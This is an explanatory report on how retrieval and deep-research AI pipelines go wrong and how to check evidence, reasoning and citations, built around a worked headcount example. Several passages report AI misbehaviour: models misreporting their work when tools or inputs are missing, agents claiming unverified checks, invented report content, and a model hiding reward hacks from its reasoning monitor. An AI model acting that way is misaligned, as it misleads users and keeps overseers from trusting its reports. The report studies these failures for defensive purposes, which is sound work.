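*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a test for whether a text contains enough information to answer a question. The text is sufficient if and only if the question has a plausible answer given the information in the text. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer "What country does Ali live in?", because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient.

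The definition does not mention the correct answer, so a system can apply it while running. Labels from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. The definition also doesn't require the context to be true. If one chunk wrongly gives 750 as the 2023 figure and another gives 900 for 2024, the context is sufficient but the answer is wrong.

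Joren's team then tested whether models guess when the context is insufficient. The larger models, which did well with sufficient context, often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining when the context was insufficient. Supplying documents also made models less likely to abstain overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and for Gemini 1.5 Pro the share fell from 100% to 18.6%. Part of this fall is expected, because the documents did answer some of the questions. But Joren and colleagues suspect that any context, relevant or not, makes a model more confident. All of these models are from 2024, so the rates don't describe current ones.

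Context that is related to the question but doesn't answer it may be the most likely to mislead a system. In one of Leung and colleagues' examples, a user asked how much a company had raised through large-scale financing in December 2018. The retrieved text covered 2018 but did not mention fundraising. The system treated that omission as evidence and answered that the company had not raised any funds that month.

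Joren and colleagues advise against having a system decline every question for which its context is insufficient, because their models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Some of these answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and others drew on the model's training, either alone or combined with a partial clue in the context. The researchers instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's estimate of its own confidence to decide when to answer. Among the answers the system gave, this raised the share that were correct by 2% to 10%.

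That policy is reasonable if the aim is to answer as many questions correctly as possible. It suits a pipeline with citations less well, because an answer the model recalled from training is ungrounded. The system could still give such an answer, as long as it adds a note that no retrieved source supports it.

An agent that can search again benefits more from knowing what is missing than from a verdict of "insufficient". *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) describes a method of asking a model several times what information the context lacks, then checking the result against the context. In the Norvik case, the missing item is the number of full-time staff in Germany in 2023, and the agent can use that description directly as its next search query.

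A model may detect that information is missing and still not report it. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) scores detection and abstention separately, much as Su and Cardie did for ambiguous questions. A pipeline that checks whether the evidence is sufficient should therefore use the result to search again or mark the figure as not found, rather than leave that decision to the model that writes the answer.

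### Irrelevant or outdated evidence

Irrelevant passages may do little harm if other passages contain the answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models on 1,000 questions and gave each model five passages. Replacing two of the relevant passages with ones that looked relevant but lacked the answer reduced the share of exact matches among answered questions only from 56.9% to 54.9%.

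An outdated passage is more dangerous because it contains the right kind of answer. The March 2023 report covers the right company, country and group of staff, and its number is about the right size. It would score well in a search, and a reranker would be unlikely to move it down.

LlamaIndex lists almost the same case, an answer from last year's report when the user asks about this year, as a symptom of searching too wide a collection. The recommended fix is to store a date with each document and filter by it. This works if the date is the period that the figures describe, which the system often has to read from the page. Filtering by a publication date of 2023 would select the report that caused the Norvik error and exclude the 2024 report that gives the 2023 figure.

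The collection may also be out of date. A company may replace a document on its website while the search index still holds the old version, or both versions. LlamaIndex recommends tracking each document by an identifier so that a new version replaces the old one, and periodically rebuilding the index instead of only adding to it. One sign of an outdated index is that the same question gets different answers on different runs, which could easily be mistaken for random guessing by the model.

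### Evidence that is false at its source

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye disease called bixonimania. It supposedly came from using screens and caused sore eyes and discolored eyelids. They described it in two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the team made the hoax easy to spot. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the team thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise in the acknowledgments, and at least one paper stated that the work was all made up.

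In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "indeed an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted the disease. Some of the chatbots' answers were to questions that asked about discolored eyelids without mentioning bixonimania. Some scientists also cited the preprints, and the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* later retracted a paper that had done so.

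The bixonimania demonstration did not measure how often chatbots repeat false claims, and the 2024 chatbots it tested are long out of date. It probably tested search more than training, since some of the answers appeared within weeks of the first posts. It was also an easy case in one respect. A false claim about a well-known disease would have to outrank thousands of accurate pages, but a search for this invented name would find only the inventor's pages.

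Anyone who read the papers in full would have seen the warnings. A pipeline that retrieved only the chunk about symptoms would have missed them, and the system would then have given a false answer that was grounded in the retrieved text and correctly cited.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* took a passage with the correct answer, replaced the answer with a plausible wrong one, and placed the passage among four others that did not contain an answer. Instructing small models to abstain when the evidence was unsound did not work in this setup. Nothing in the other four passages contradicted the false one, so a model could have recognized the error only if it already knew the answer.

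AI systems now also add false material to the sources that other systems search. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers from three preprint collections and PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles. The study looked for each cited title in large databases of publications and then in Google Scholar. Some titles had failed to match even before language models were widely used, because of odd formatting or gaps in the databases, so the study counted only the increase above that earlier rate as hallucinated.

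By August 2025, this excess had reached 0.27% of references in PubMed Central and 1.91% in SSRN, a collection of mostly social science papers. The best-known result is an estimate of 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025. This number is less exact than it looks because it extends the trends up to August through the end of the year. It could still be too low, because it covers only titles that don't exist. It excludes citations of real papers that don't support the claim, which the researchers think are more common.

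Other audits give reasons for caution about the method. After a second check, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) withdrew its earlier finding that 17% of the citations it examined could not be resolved. Mistakes in extracting references from PDF files had produced the same signs as invented references. The baseline partly protects Zhao and colleagues' results from this problem because it removes extraction errors that stayed constant over time. They also took the references for most of the papers in arXiv, the largest preprint collection in their study, directly from the source files.

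Maxim Topaz and colleagues reported far fewer cases in a letter to *The Lancet*. They found 4,046 fabricated citations in 2,810 biomedical papers, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), which compares the two audits. Topaz's team verified only references with a standard identifier, such as a DOI, and an invented reference may well lack one. Both audits still show an increase. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the proportion of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

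Most references are still real, but a pipeline needs to detect the false ones. Avoiding disreputable papers won't be enough, because Zhao and colleagues found that false references were spread thinly over many otherwise normal papers. They also found that 85.3% of the false references in a sample of biology preprints survived into the published version. Looking up the title may not be enough either, because Google Scholar can list a nonexistent work as a separate entry once several papers cite it. An agent should therefore open the cited work instead of relying on a record of it.

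### Evidence that never arrived

Sometimes there is no evidence to check because the fetch failed. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an essay credited to the AI model Claude, lists several ways this happens: an upload fails, a scanned document contains no readable text, the system cuts a file off at a length limit, or a link leads to a login page. The model may receive nothing, or a few lines of the wrong text, with no error message. It can still write a convincing summary from the file name and the user's question.

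OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports how often a model's response misrepresented what the model had done or thought, which OpenAI calls deception. One test gave the models broken browsing tools. Another asked them questions about scientific charts with all the images removed.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Missing images | 87% | 9% |

The improvement is large, but OpenAI had trained GPT-5 Thinking on similar tasks, with disabled tools and missing inputs, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. The gain was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a broader set of questions that a model should decline. GPT-5 Thinking declined 53% of the time when it should have, compared with 44% for o3.

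*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes similar tests run by the company. On 500 prompts that required a tool the model did not have, this 2026 model avoided making things up 84.8% of the time, compared with 26.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. On 500 prompts with missing attachments or unfilled placeholders, Mythos Preview's rate was 93.8%. Earlier models had often written out an imaginary command and result.

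Newer models are clearly better at this, but a deep research system may fetch a hundred pages for one report, so even a small rate of invention matters. Partial failures are harder to notice. In 2026, users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reported that it sometimes invented results when some of its parallel tasks were canceled or came back empty.

The program that carries out a fetch can detect whether it failed, so the pipeline should take the status from the program rather than from the model's account. Signed records of tool calls make that status harder to fake. The program should also distinguish a search that found nothing from one that did not run, because both return an empty list but only the first is evidence about what exists. Even a fetch that the program reports as successful may have returned a cookie notice, so the pipeline must also check the returned text.

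### Checking each source

A checker should first confirm that the fetch succeeded and returned the intended document, including the relevant part. The checker should then find the exact sentence or table row that supports the figure, in the original page and not in a summary, and read around it to find the period and scope. The period may differ from the publication date, and the scope includes details such as the place and the group of people covered. If any of this is missing, the checker should not pass the figure to the reasoning stage under a label that the page doesn't support.

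For the faulty Norvik run, the check gives this result:

| | First figure | Second figure |
|---|---|---|
| What the system recorded | 750 for 2023 | 900 for 2024 |
| Fetch | Complete report | Complete report |
| Decisive passage | Row for Germany, full-time | Row for Germany, full-time |
| Period on the page | 31 December 2022 | 31 December 2024 |
| Scope | Correct | Correct |
| Result | Wrong year | Accept |

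The system should correct the label on the 750 and search again for the 2023 figure. If it finds the correct figure of 800, perhaps in the same report as the 900, the answer becomes 12.5%. Otherwise, it should pass on "not found" instead of a number.

A model can do most of this checking if it is given the original text and not just the chunk that caused the error. If the splitting step removed the date, a checker given only that chunk cannot discover that 750 is the figure for 2022.

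None of this would reveal that Norvik had published a wrong number. To detect that, the system needs a second, independent source for the facts, such as a filing with a public register. News articles that repeat the company's report would not count, however many there are.

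## Checking the reasoning from evidence to conclusion

Suppose the evidence stage passes on the right figures for Norvik's full-time staff in Germany: 800 for 2023 and 900 for 2024. The reasoning stage finds the increase of 100 but divides it by 900 instead of 800. The answer reports growth of 11.1%, which looks just as believable as the correct 12.5%. A reader who opened the staff table would find 800 and 900 there and probably stop checking.

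### Wrong calculations and invalid inferences

*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li et al., 2026), a survey of 312 papers and company reports, separates unsupported premises from invalid inferences because they need different repairs. If the system uses an unsupported premise, such as 750 as the 2023 figure, someone has to go back to the source, whereas if it divides by the wrong year's figure, only the calculation needs correcting.

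In one of the survey's examples, a model working on a longer problem needed the remainder when 1,024 is divided by 33. The remainder is 1, because 31 × 33 = 1,023, but the model wrote 29. It then got three more remainders wrong and used them in later multiplications. Its final answer agreed with its working, so a checker that only compared the two would have missed the errors.

It can be hard to tell from a wrong conclusion whether a model reasoned badly or started from false information. In a graph-coloring puzzle, a model has to give connected points different colors. Yu and colleagues report that some errors on these puzzles may start with connections that the model invented. In those cases, the model reasons coherently from the invented connections, so teaching it better logic wouldn't help much.

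Some invalid inferences contain no wrong numbers. A model might conclude from headcounts of 800 and 900 that Norvik hired 100 full-time people in Germany in 2024. The subtraction is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, since the company could have hired 160 people and lost 60. A checker can look for such errors by trying to describe a situation in which all the evidence is true but the conclusion is false. If it can, the evidence doesn't establish the conclusion, and the system should either weaken the claim ("the workforce grew by 100") or search for the missing fact.

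### Recalculating the answer

For a numerical answer, the simplest check is to do the calculation again. The checker takes the formula from the question, the figures from the evidence, and leaves the arithmetic to a program. Percentage growth from 2023 to 2024 is the change divided by the 2023 figure:

(900 − 800) / 800 = 0.125

The check gives 12.5%, so the 11.1% is wrong. Working backwards also shows the error, because growth of 11.1% from 800 would give about 889 people, and the table has 900.

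Letting the original model write and run a program doesn't replace this check. A program that divides 100 by 900 will run without errors and return 11.1%, even if that is the wrong formula. The checker should therefore write down the formula before looking at the model's working, for the same reason it should list the restrictions in a question before reading the plan. Yu and colleagues make a related point about software, where stricter tests reject some programs that weaker tests accept.

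The checker should also take the figures from the retrieved page rather than the model's working, because the model may have used a number that isn't on the page.

### When memory overrides the retrieved text

A model that receives the right passage can still use information from its training data instead. Suppose its training data included a forecast that Norvik would have 850 full-time staff in Germany in 2024. The model receives the table with 900, calculates with 850 anyway, and reports growth of 6.25% with a link to the table. Recalculating from the model's own figures, 800 and 850, also gives 6.25%, so the checker finds the error only by using the 900 from the table.

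For facts that change, such as staff numbers, a recent page is usually a better source than what a model learned in training. But the page can be wrong. In the earlier sotorasib example, a model's correct recall of the drug's target would have been good reason to doubt the misprinted page. When the two sources conflict, a pipeline that offers citations should report the retrieved value, note the disagreement, and look for another source.

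There is little evidence on how often a model answers from memory when a document gives a different answer. Joren and colleagues show that memory contributes even when a model has documents to use, but not how often it overrides them. Yu and colleagues mention studies in which models made too little use of the supplied text. One possible explanation is that models give more weight to whether a claim seems relevant than to whether anything supports it, but the survey rates the evidence for this as limited or mixed. A builder can measure the problem in a particular pipeline by changing the evidence and rerunning the reasoning stage.

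### Whether reasoning models hallucinate more

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it gives its final answer. It might seem that such a model would also make fewer factual errors. In April 2025, OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* reported the opposite for two new reasoning models. On PersonQA, the company's set of questions about people, both hallucinated more often than the earlier o1. Willison (2025), in *21st April 2025*, a blog post, reproduces the results:

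| Model | Correct | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

The result attracted many headlines, but Willison doubted it deserved them because OpenAI seemed to have published no further details of the test. The result also can't show that reasoning causes hallucination, because o1 was a reasoning model too.

The rows don't add up to 100%, presumably because the models left the remaining questions unanswered. If so, o1 attempted 63% of the questions and o3 attempted 92%. Of the extra 29 percentage points, 12 were right answers and 17 were wrong. On this reading, o3 could answer more questions correctly than o1 but also guessed much more, which is consistent with the argument by Kalai and colleagues that tests reward guessing.

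Other researchers found similar increases. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, cite several studies in which reasoning models hallucinated more than other models on factual questions, or were worse at declining questions that had no answer. The survey covers papers up to June 2025.

Yu and colleagues are more cautious about the cause, because most of these comparisons involve models that also differ in their training data and rewards. In one study of 12 pairs of models, the results depended on the training method. All four models that learned first from worked examples and then from rewards improved on both sets of factual questions, while the three trained only with rewards got worse on one of the sets. Yu's team searched 58 sources for a comparison in which one specific change improved reasoning and made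 factual answers less reliable, and found none. The question remains open because few of the studies could have isolated such an effect.

Newer reasoning models differ widely in how often they guess. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all questions the model didn't get right. This measure is harsher than OpenAI's. Applied to the PersonQA results, it would give o1 a rate of 30% and o3 a rate of 80%.

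Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have a rate of 4%, the lowest in the test. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports rates of 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. Its net score (the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones) is 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, more than half of the 21% that it didn't get right.

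The models that guess least don't necessarily know the most. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives both measures for an earlier version of the questions:

| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 15% | About 7.5% | 42 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 51% | About 19% | 43 |

The net scores are almost equal, but Argon's behavior seems preferable in a pipeline. If a model responds "I don't know", the system can search for the answer, but a confident wrong answer gives it no signal to search. These tests measure recall, though, so a low hallucination rate doesn't guarantee that a model will use the right year's figure when it divides.

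### Defending an early answer

Everything a language model has written so far becomes part of the input for what it writes next. A wrong answer at the start of a response therefore influences the explanation that follows. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested this on ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and GPT-4. They used 500 yes-or-no questions of each of three kinds:

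- whether a number is prime
- whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college
- whether a series of flights connected two cities

"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" tests GPT-4 and ChatGPT on yes-or-no questions that the researchers thought a model could not solve in the single step it takes to produce its first word. Both models nevertheless began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time. GPT-4 answered only 16.6% of the questions correctly, and ChatGPT 39.9%.

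The models gave invented reasons for their wrong answers. GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime and gave its factors as 13 and 745, which multiply to 9,685. When the researchers asked in a new session whether 13 was a factor, GPT-4 correctly answered no. GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims when asked about them separately, and ChatGPT rejected 67%. The models could apparently have avoided many of these claims but made them to fit an answer they had already given. Zhang and colleagues called this hallucination snowballing.

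The accuracy figures look worse than they should because all the questions of one kind had the same correct answer. A model with a habit of giving the other answer would get nearly all of them wrong. The 87% also needs caution, because the follow-up questions covered only false claims and so don't show how often GPT-4 would have rejected true ones.

Prompting the models to think step by step greatly reduced their errors. They answered every senator question correctly, and their error rates fell to 10% or less on prime numbers and 30% or less on flights. But in about 95% of the cases where GPT-4 still failed, it made a false claim in its reasoning, rather than in an initial answer, that it could identify as false when asked separately. In one case, ChatGPT listed three flights from a city that had only two, then chose the invented flight for its route.

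Current reasoning models reason before they answer by default, so they should be less prone to committing to an answer in their first word. They can still commit too early within the reasoning. A study by Lu and others, cited by Wang and colleagues, found that reasoning models tended to amplify errors in their reasoning instead of correcting them. In another study, described by Yu and colleagues, extra reasoning helped a model recall more facts, but its final answers were less accurate when the reasoning contained a wrong fact. The researchers didn't insert the wrong facts, so harder questions may have caused both the wrong facts and the wrong answers.

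Correcting a faulty step may not correct the conclusion. Yu and colleagues discuss an experiment in which models could accept a valid correction to one step and still reach the same final answer. After a correction, the system should therefore redo the conclusion and every step that used the old result.

A model could easily use the Norvik figures to defend an early mistake. It might begin its reasoning with "growth was roughly 20%", perhaps because of an inaccurately recalled news story. It could then get exactly 20% from the staff table by using either the 2022 figure or the totals for all staff, as in the earlier faulty runs. The numbers would be real and from the right page, and the only invented part of the explanation could be the claim that they answer the question.

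A useful check is to give a model the question and the evidence in a new session, without the first conclusion or the reasoning behind it, and compare the two results. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports this, since their models recognized most of their errors when the earlier answer was no longer in their context. The new session needs to start from the original evidence. If it starts from a summary that gives 750 as the 2023 figure, the model will probably repeat the error, and comparing the results won't reveal it.

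### What the written reasoning can show

Many systems display some of a model's reasoning. Yu and colleagues point out that this is generated text, and not necessarily a transcript of the computation that produced the answer. The provider may also show only a summary, and readers can't use it to check the steps it leaves out.

Checking that the written steps are correct is different from checking that they produced the answer. Suppose a model reproduces "12.5%" from an article about Norvik in its training data, then adds the calculation (900 − 800) / 800. The calculation is correct, but the model would have given the same answer without the table. If Norvik later corrected its figures, the system might still report 12.5%.

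The answer can also contradict the reasoning. In another example from Yu and colleagues, a model was asked which pairs of clues were enough to identify a two-digit number. It correctly worked out that the first clue, combined with either of the other two, gave 43. It then wrongly concluded that the second and third clues were also enough, although both established only that the digits differed by one. The option it chose conflicted with its correct results. A checker can catch such contradictions by reading the reasoning, but agreement between the answer and the reasoning doesn't prove that either is right.

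Training can make written reasoning less informative. Google analyzed this effect in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). It looked for reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, in a training run that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

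Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run without access to the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the change. The affected run was small and not part of any production model, so the percentages can't be applied to Gemini as people use it.

Less obvious pressures can have a similar effect. A developer might train a model to keep its reasoning short simply to save money, but according to Yu and colleagues, this training can remove the signs that a monitor relies on, with little loss of accuracy.

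Written reasoning is still worth checking, because a wrong step, such as a division by 900, is easy to see if the model has written it down. A mistake in the text is a good reason to reject or redo the conclusion, but finding none is a much weaker reason to accept it, especially if the system shows only a summary of its reasoning.

### Changing the evidence

To find out whether an answer depends on the evidence, Yu and colleagues say, one has to change a premise or a step and observe what happens to the answer. For Norvik, the checker changes the 2024 figure from 900 to 1,000 and runs the reasoning stage again. The correct result is now:

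(1,000 − 800) / 800 = 0.25

The answer should change from 12.5% to 25%. If it stays at 12.5%, it did not come from the retrieved figure. Other results are informative too:

| Answer with 900 | Answer with 1,000 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 25% | The model used the figure and the right formula |
| 12.5% | 12.5% | The answer came from memory or another source |
| 11.1% | 20% | The model used the figure but divided by the wrong year |
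| 12.5% | A warning that the figures conflict | The model compared the new figure with its memory or another passage |

In the third row, the model's answer changed with the evidence but was wrong both times. A changed answer therefore isn't enough to show that the reasoning is sound, and the checker has to work out the expected answer in advance. In the fourth row, the model may have been right to warn about the altered figure, since the figure is false, so it would be unwise to count the warning as a failure.

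The test needs some care:

1. Save the passages that the reasoning stage received, and turn off searching. Otherwise, the system may simply retrieve the original figure again.
2. Change every copy of the figure and anything calculated from it. If another passage still says "900" or "up 12.5%", the model may reasonably use that.
3. Choose a plausible new value. A model that rejects a jump from 800 to 90,000 is showing good sense, and the result would say little about how it treats ordinary figures.
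4. Run both versions several times, because a model's answers can vary even when the evidence doesn't.
5. Keep the altered text out of the system's memory and search index, so that no real user receives an answer based on it.

Each figure needs its own test, because a model could read the 2024 figure from the page but recall the 2023 figure from training, and the first test would not reveal this. If the checker changes only the 2023 figure from 800 to 600, the answer should be 50%. The checker can also delete a figure, and the reasoning stage should then report that it is missing. If the stage still answers 12.5%, it has relied on its training or guessed.

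Running these tests on every answer would take a lot of computation, so a builder might run them on a sample of questions whenever the model or its instructions change. Recalculation takes little enough computation to run on every numerical answer. The two checks also find different errors. If the model recalls 12.5% from memory instead of working it out from the evidence, the answer passes recalculation because the number is correct. Only changing the evidence shows that the figure came from memory.

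## Checking the written answer against its sources

The writing stage can add errors to a correct result. In another faulty run, the Norvik pipeline finds the right figures, calculates 12.5%, and writes: "Norvik's full-time workforce in Germany grew by 12.5%, from 800 people in 2023 to 900 in 2024, thanks to its new factory in Leipzig." The sentence ends with a citation to the company's staff report, which contains both figures but never mentions Leipzig.

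None of the earlier checks would catch this error. The plan matches the question, the figures have the right labels, and the calculation is correct. The factory first appears in the final text, so someone has to compare that text with the report.

### How writing adds errors

Sometimes a model invents content because the format requires it. If a report template has the heading "Reasons for growth" and the evidence contains none, the model can leave the section blank or make something up. The AI team at Oppo, a Chinese phone maker, found many inventions of this kind using FINDER, a set of 100 complex research tasks, and DEFT, a classification of errors into 14 types. According to The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts*, the team examined about 1,000 reports. It attributed 39% of the errors to writing, 33% to retrieval and 28% to reasoning. The most common type, nearly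 20% of all errors, was plausible but invented content.

One system gave an investment fund's return as exactly 30.2% a year over 20 years, a figure it had probably made up, since data that specific isn't public. Another listed 24 references and claimed to have verified them all, but several links were dead and others led to reviews instead of the original research. When systems couldn't access a database they had planned to analyze, they filled the section with invented content instead of changing the plan.

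Among the 2025 systems in this test, Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the best score for report quality, 51 out of 100, and OpenAI's o3 Deep Research had the most accurate citations, about 66% of them correct. DEFT's percentages are shares of errors, so they don't show how often a report contains invented content.

Zhan and colleagues count misattribution separately from fabrication in their DeepHalluBench test. Misattribution can happen when a model merges notes from several pages. If the 800 comes from one staff report and the 900 from the next, the writer may cite the second report for both. The figures are right, but a reader who opens the second report may not find the 800.

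The answer can also leave out a decisive fact. Suppose a footnote in the staff report explains that the 900 includes 40 people who joined when Norvik bought another company. Without them, growth would have been (860 − 800) / 800, or 7.5%. An answer that gives 12.5% and omits the footnote contains no false claim, and all its citations are correct. To find the omission, a checker has to start from the evidence and look for anything that would change the reader's conclusion.

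Qualifications can disappear when a model combines many sources. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this smoothing in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. A smoothed conclusion has some support, but it is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole justifies. For example, one report concluded that generating images from discrete tokens looked more promising than the approach used by the image generator Stable Diffusion. In a paper that the report cited, people preferred images from the paper's token model, Emu3, to those from a version of Stable Diffusion, but a table in the same paper showed that Emu3 scored lower on an automatic test.

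To measure smoothing, Singha Roy's team had one model search the cited documents for evidence supporting each main conclusion, and another search for anything that limited or contradicted it. A judge model then scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. The researchers consider a score of 3 or more materially misleading. On the largest of four question sets, the share of conclusions scoring that high ranged from 27% for GPT Sol 5.6 to 93% for Gemini Deep Research, and was 52% for Claude Opus 5.5. Scores of 5, which include pure inventions, were rare. Most of the misleading conclusions therefore had some support, and a checker that only looked for support might have passed them.

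*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a test of eight models on research tasks, also found more overstatement than fabrication. It recorded 625 cases of overclaiming and 498 of omitted limitations, compared with 312 of fabricated methods or citations.

### Citation precision and recall

Two measures describe how well an answer's citations support it. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they accompany. Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations support, normally leaving out sentences that need no citation, such as "This report has three parts."

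Suppose an answer contains 20 claims that need a citation. Of these, 16 carry one citation each, and 12 of those citations support their claim. Then:

precision = 12 / 16 = 75%

recall = 12 / 20 = 60%

Eight claims lack a supporting citation. Four of them have the wrong citation and four have none, but only the wrong citations lower precision. A system could therefore reach 100% precision by citing one easy claim correctly and leaving the other 19 uncited, though its recall would be 5%. A seller who quotes only precision may be leaving out the more important number.

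Deleting the four uncited claims would raise recall from 60% to 75%. This improves the answer if the claims were padding but makes it worse if the user needed them.

Neither measure tests whether the claims are true. They also don't count omissions, so the answer that left out the footnote about the 40 extra people would score 100% on both.

The names of these measures vary. Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, in *DeepTRACE*, a method for auditing search and research systems, call precision "citation accuracy". They also measure "citation thoroughness", which is easy to confuse with recall. To calculate it, they count every pair of a claim and a listed source that supports it, then take the share of those pairs that the answer cites. If three listed sources support a claim and the answer cites one of them, the claim counts fully towards recall, but its thoroughness is only one third.

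### What citation audits have found

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked public search and research systems 303 questions. Of these, 168 were about debated subjects, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", and 135 came from experts in various fields. A program split each answer into statements and downloaded the listed sources. A model then judged which sources supported each statement. The results are from August 27, 2025.

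Four search engines with AI answers left between 23% and 47% of their relevant statements without support from any listed source. Their citation accuracy was between 40% and 68%. The results for deep research systems varied much more:

| System | Statements without support | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| YouChat | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
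| Perplexity | 97.5% | 58.0% |

The deep research figures may be unreliable, and some look like mistakes. For GPT-5 and two other configurations, the share of statements that were relevant and the share without support add up to exactly 100%, although the definitions don't require this. The paper also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in one place and 40.3% in another. The judge model's judgments correlated only moderately with people's (0.62 on 100 checks). About 15% of the sources were unreadable to the program, so it may have counted some statements as unsupported because their source was behind a paywall.

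The answers to debated questions were often one-sided, giving arguments for only one position. GPT-5's deep research answers were one-sided for 55% of these questions, and Copilot's for 95%. Checking citations one by one would not reveal this kind of omission.

Newer audits still find unsupported claims. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reports an analysis in which one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, lacked support from their sources. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-source deep research systems, which did much worse. Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, although all three ranked near the top of a leaderboard for such systems in May 2026. TrajectoryKit ran on a small model and often invented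 a precise statistic, then cited a source that didn't contain it.

*LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) checked 77,272 claims in memos by four AI agents and counted unverified claims separately from refuted ones:

| Agent | Fully verified | Partially verified | Unverified | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 47.4% | 26.6% | 5.2% | 1.8% |
| Claude | 37.3% | 42.5% | 10.6% | 1.3% |
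| DeepSeek | 45.8% | 35.5% | 7.9% | 1.2% |
| Qwen | 44.0% | 37.4% | 6.7% | 1.2% |

The audit classed the remaining claims as "not applicable". Fewer than half of each agent's claims passed in full, but the checkers refuted fewer than 2%. Even this small share matters to an investor. Codex's 360 memos contained 402 refuted claims, an average of slightly more than one per memo, and most of these claims had wrong numbers.

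### How much of the error arises in writing

Wu tested the writing stage more directly in *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports* (published August 12, 2026), which introduces an audit, CLAIMPROBE, and a writing method, CLAIMWRITER.

CLAIMPROBE splits a report into claims and compares them with the evidence the system retrieved. It measures hallucination, misattribution, the quality of citation practice, and necessary-fact recall, the share of the facts needed for a good answer that the report includes. Necessary-fact recall covers the omissions that citation precision and recall miss. Wu found that strong research pipelines could leave out key evidence and misattribute claims while their scores on rubrics (lists of criteria for a good report) stayed the same.

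A result from *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) may help explain this. When models gave each report a single overall score, the scores agreed with human judgments less than 60% of the time. Once a model had judged a report to be good overall, it rarely examined the details.

CLAIMWRITER extracts facts from the sources before drafting the answer. It assigns these facts to an outline based on the user's question, then drafts each section from claims that are still linked to their sources. Under a heading such as "Reasons for growth", the model would start from the facts available for that section, and if there were none, the gap would be visible before it began to write.

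Wu replaced only the report-writing component of three existing research systems with CLAIMWRITER. Hallucination fell by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5, and necessary-fact recall rose by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7, while overall report quality stayed largely the same.

These factors give a rough estimate of how much error came from the original writers. Reducing hallucination by a factor of 2.6 removes 1 − 1/2.6, or about 62%, of it, and a factor of 4.5 removes about 78%. So these systems could have avoided roughly 62% to 78% of their hallucinations without changing the searches. Some of the remaining hallucinations may also have come from writing, since CLAIMWRITER presumably makes mistakes too.

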